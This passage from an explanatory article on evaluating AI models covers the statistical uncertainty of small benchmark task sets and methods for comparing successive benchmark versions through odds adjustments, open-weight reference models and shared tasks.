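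This approach takes a lot of computing and work by scientists. The agents ran for 1,943 hours in total, and six of the problems each needed a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The scientists made 112 corrections to the task descriptions and criteria. An open problem also expires once someone solves it. Lee and colleagues have released the agents' attempts, which future models could learn from.

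### Comparing one version with the next

Most of these remedies produce small sets of tasks, and a score on a small set is imprecise. Suppose a model would pass a share p of all the tasks that a pipeline could produce. Its score on n randomly chosen tasks would typically differ from p by the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 80 per cent of 25 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true pass rate is therefore about 64 to 96 per cent. The difference between scores on two versions of a benchmark is even more uncertain, because both scores contain this error.

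| Tasks in each version | Standard error of one score near 80% | Difference between versions needed for statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 490 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

At BioStudyBench's rate of 25 tasks per quarter, collecting 490 would take almost five years, and most of them would have expired by then.

Running each task several times helps only a little. Li and colleagues give a margin of 2.3 points for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate, but this measures how much its score varied over three attempts at the same 25 tasks, not how it would do on 25 others. If a model always passes the same tasks, three attempts provide no more information than one, and the standard error at an 80 per cent pass rate stays at 8 points. Even if chance alone decided every attempt, the error would fall only to 4.6 points.

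A new version may also be easier or harder than the old one. Suppose model A passes 80 per cent of version 1, and a later model, B, passes 85 per cent of version 2. B may be better, or version 2 may be easier. Testers can find out by running A on version 2, which is fair because A's training cutoff came before the new papers. Running B on version 1 might not be fair, because B may have been trained on the papers behind it. If A passes 70 per cent of version 2, B leads by 15 points on the same tasks.

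Testers can also estimate what B would have scored on version 1. A's odds of passing were 4 (80 to 20) on version 1 and 2.33 (70 to 30) on version 2, so they were 1.71 times as high on version 1. B's odds on version 2 are 5.67 (85 to 15). Multiplying them by 1.71 gives estimated odds of 9.71 on version 1, or a pass rate of 91 per cent.

This calculation assumes, like a difference-in-differences comparison, that the change in difficulty affects both models equally. Its result is also very uncertain with 25 tasks per version. If the three scores were independent, the 95 per cent range for B's estimated score would be about 64 to 98 per cent. The range should be somewhat narrower because A and B took the same version 2 tasks, and testing several older models would narrow it further.

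Rerunning a model on BioStudyBench three times with data takes up to 112 hours of running time, and the model must still be available. Developers can withdraw a commercial model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Four of the eight models Li and colleagues tested are open-weight, so they could serve as fixed points for comparing future versions.

Shared tasks are another way to link two versions of a benchmark. If model A takes only version 1 and model B only version 2, their results on the shared tasks compare the models directly, and the remaining tasks help show which version is harder. The papers behind the shared tasks must postdate both models' training cutoffs, which a builder can arrange by overlapping the publication windows. For example, one version could cover July to September and the next September to November, with the September tasks in both.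 With ten shared tasks, a pass rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The builder would also have to withhold the shared tasks when releasing the rest of the first version.
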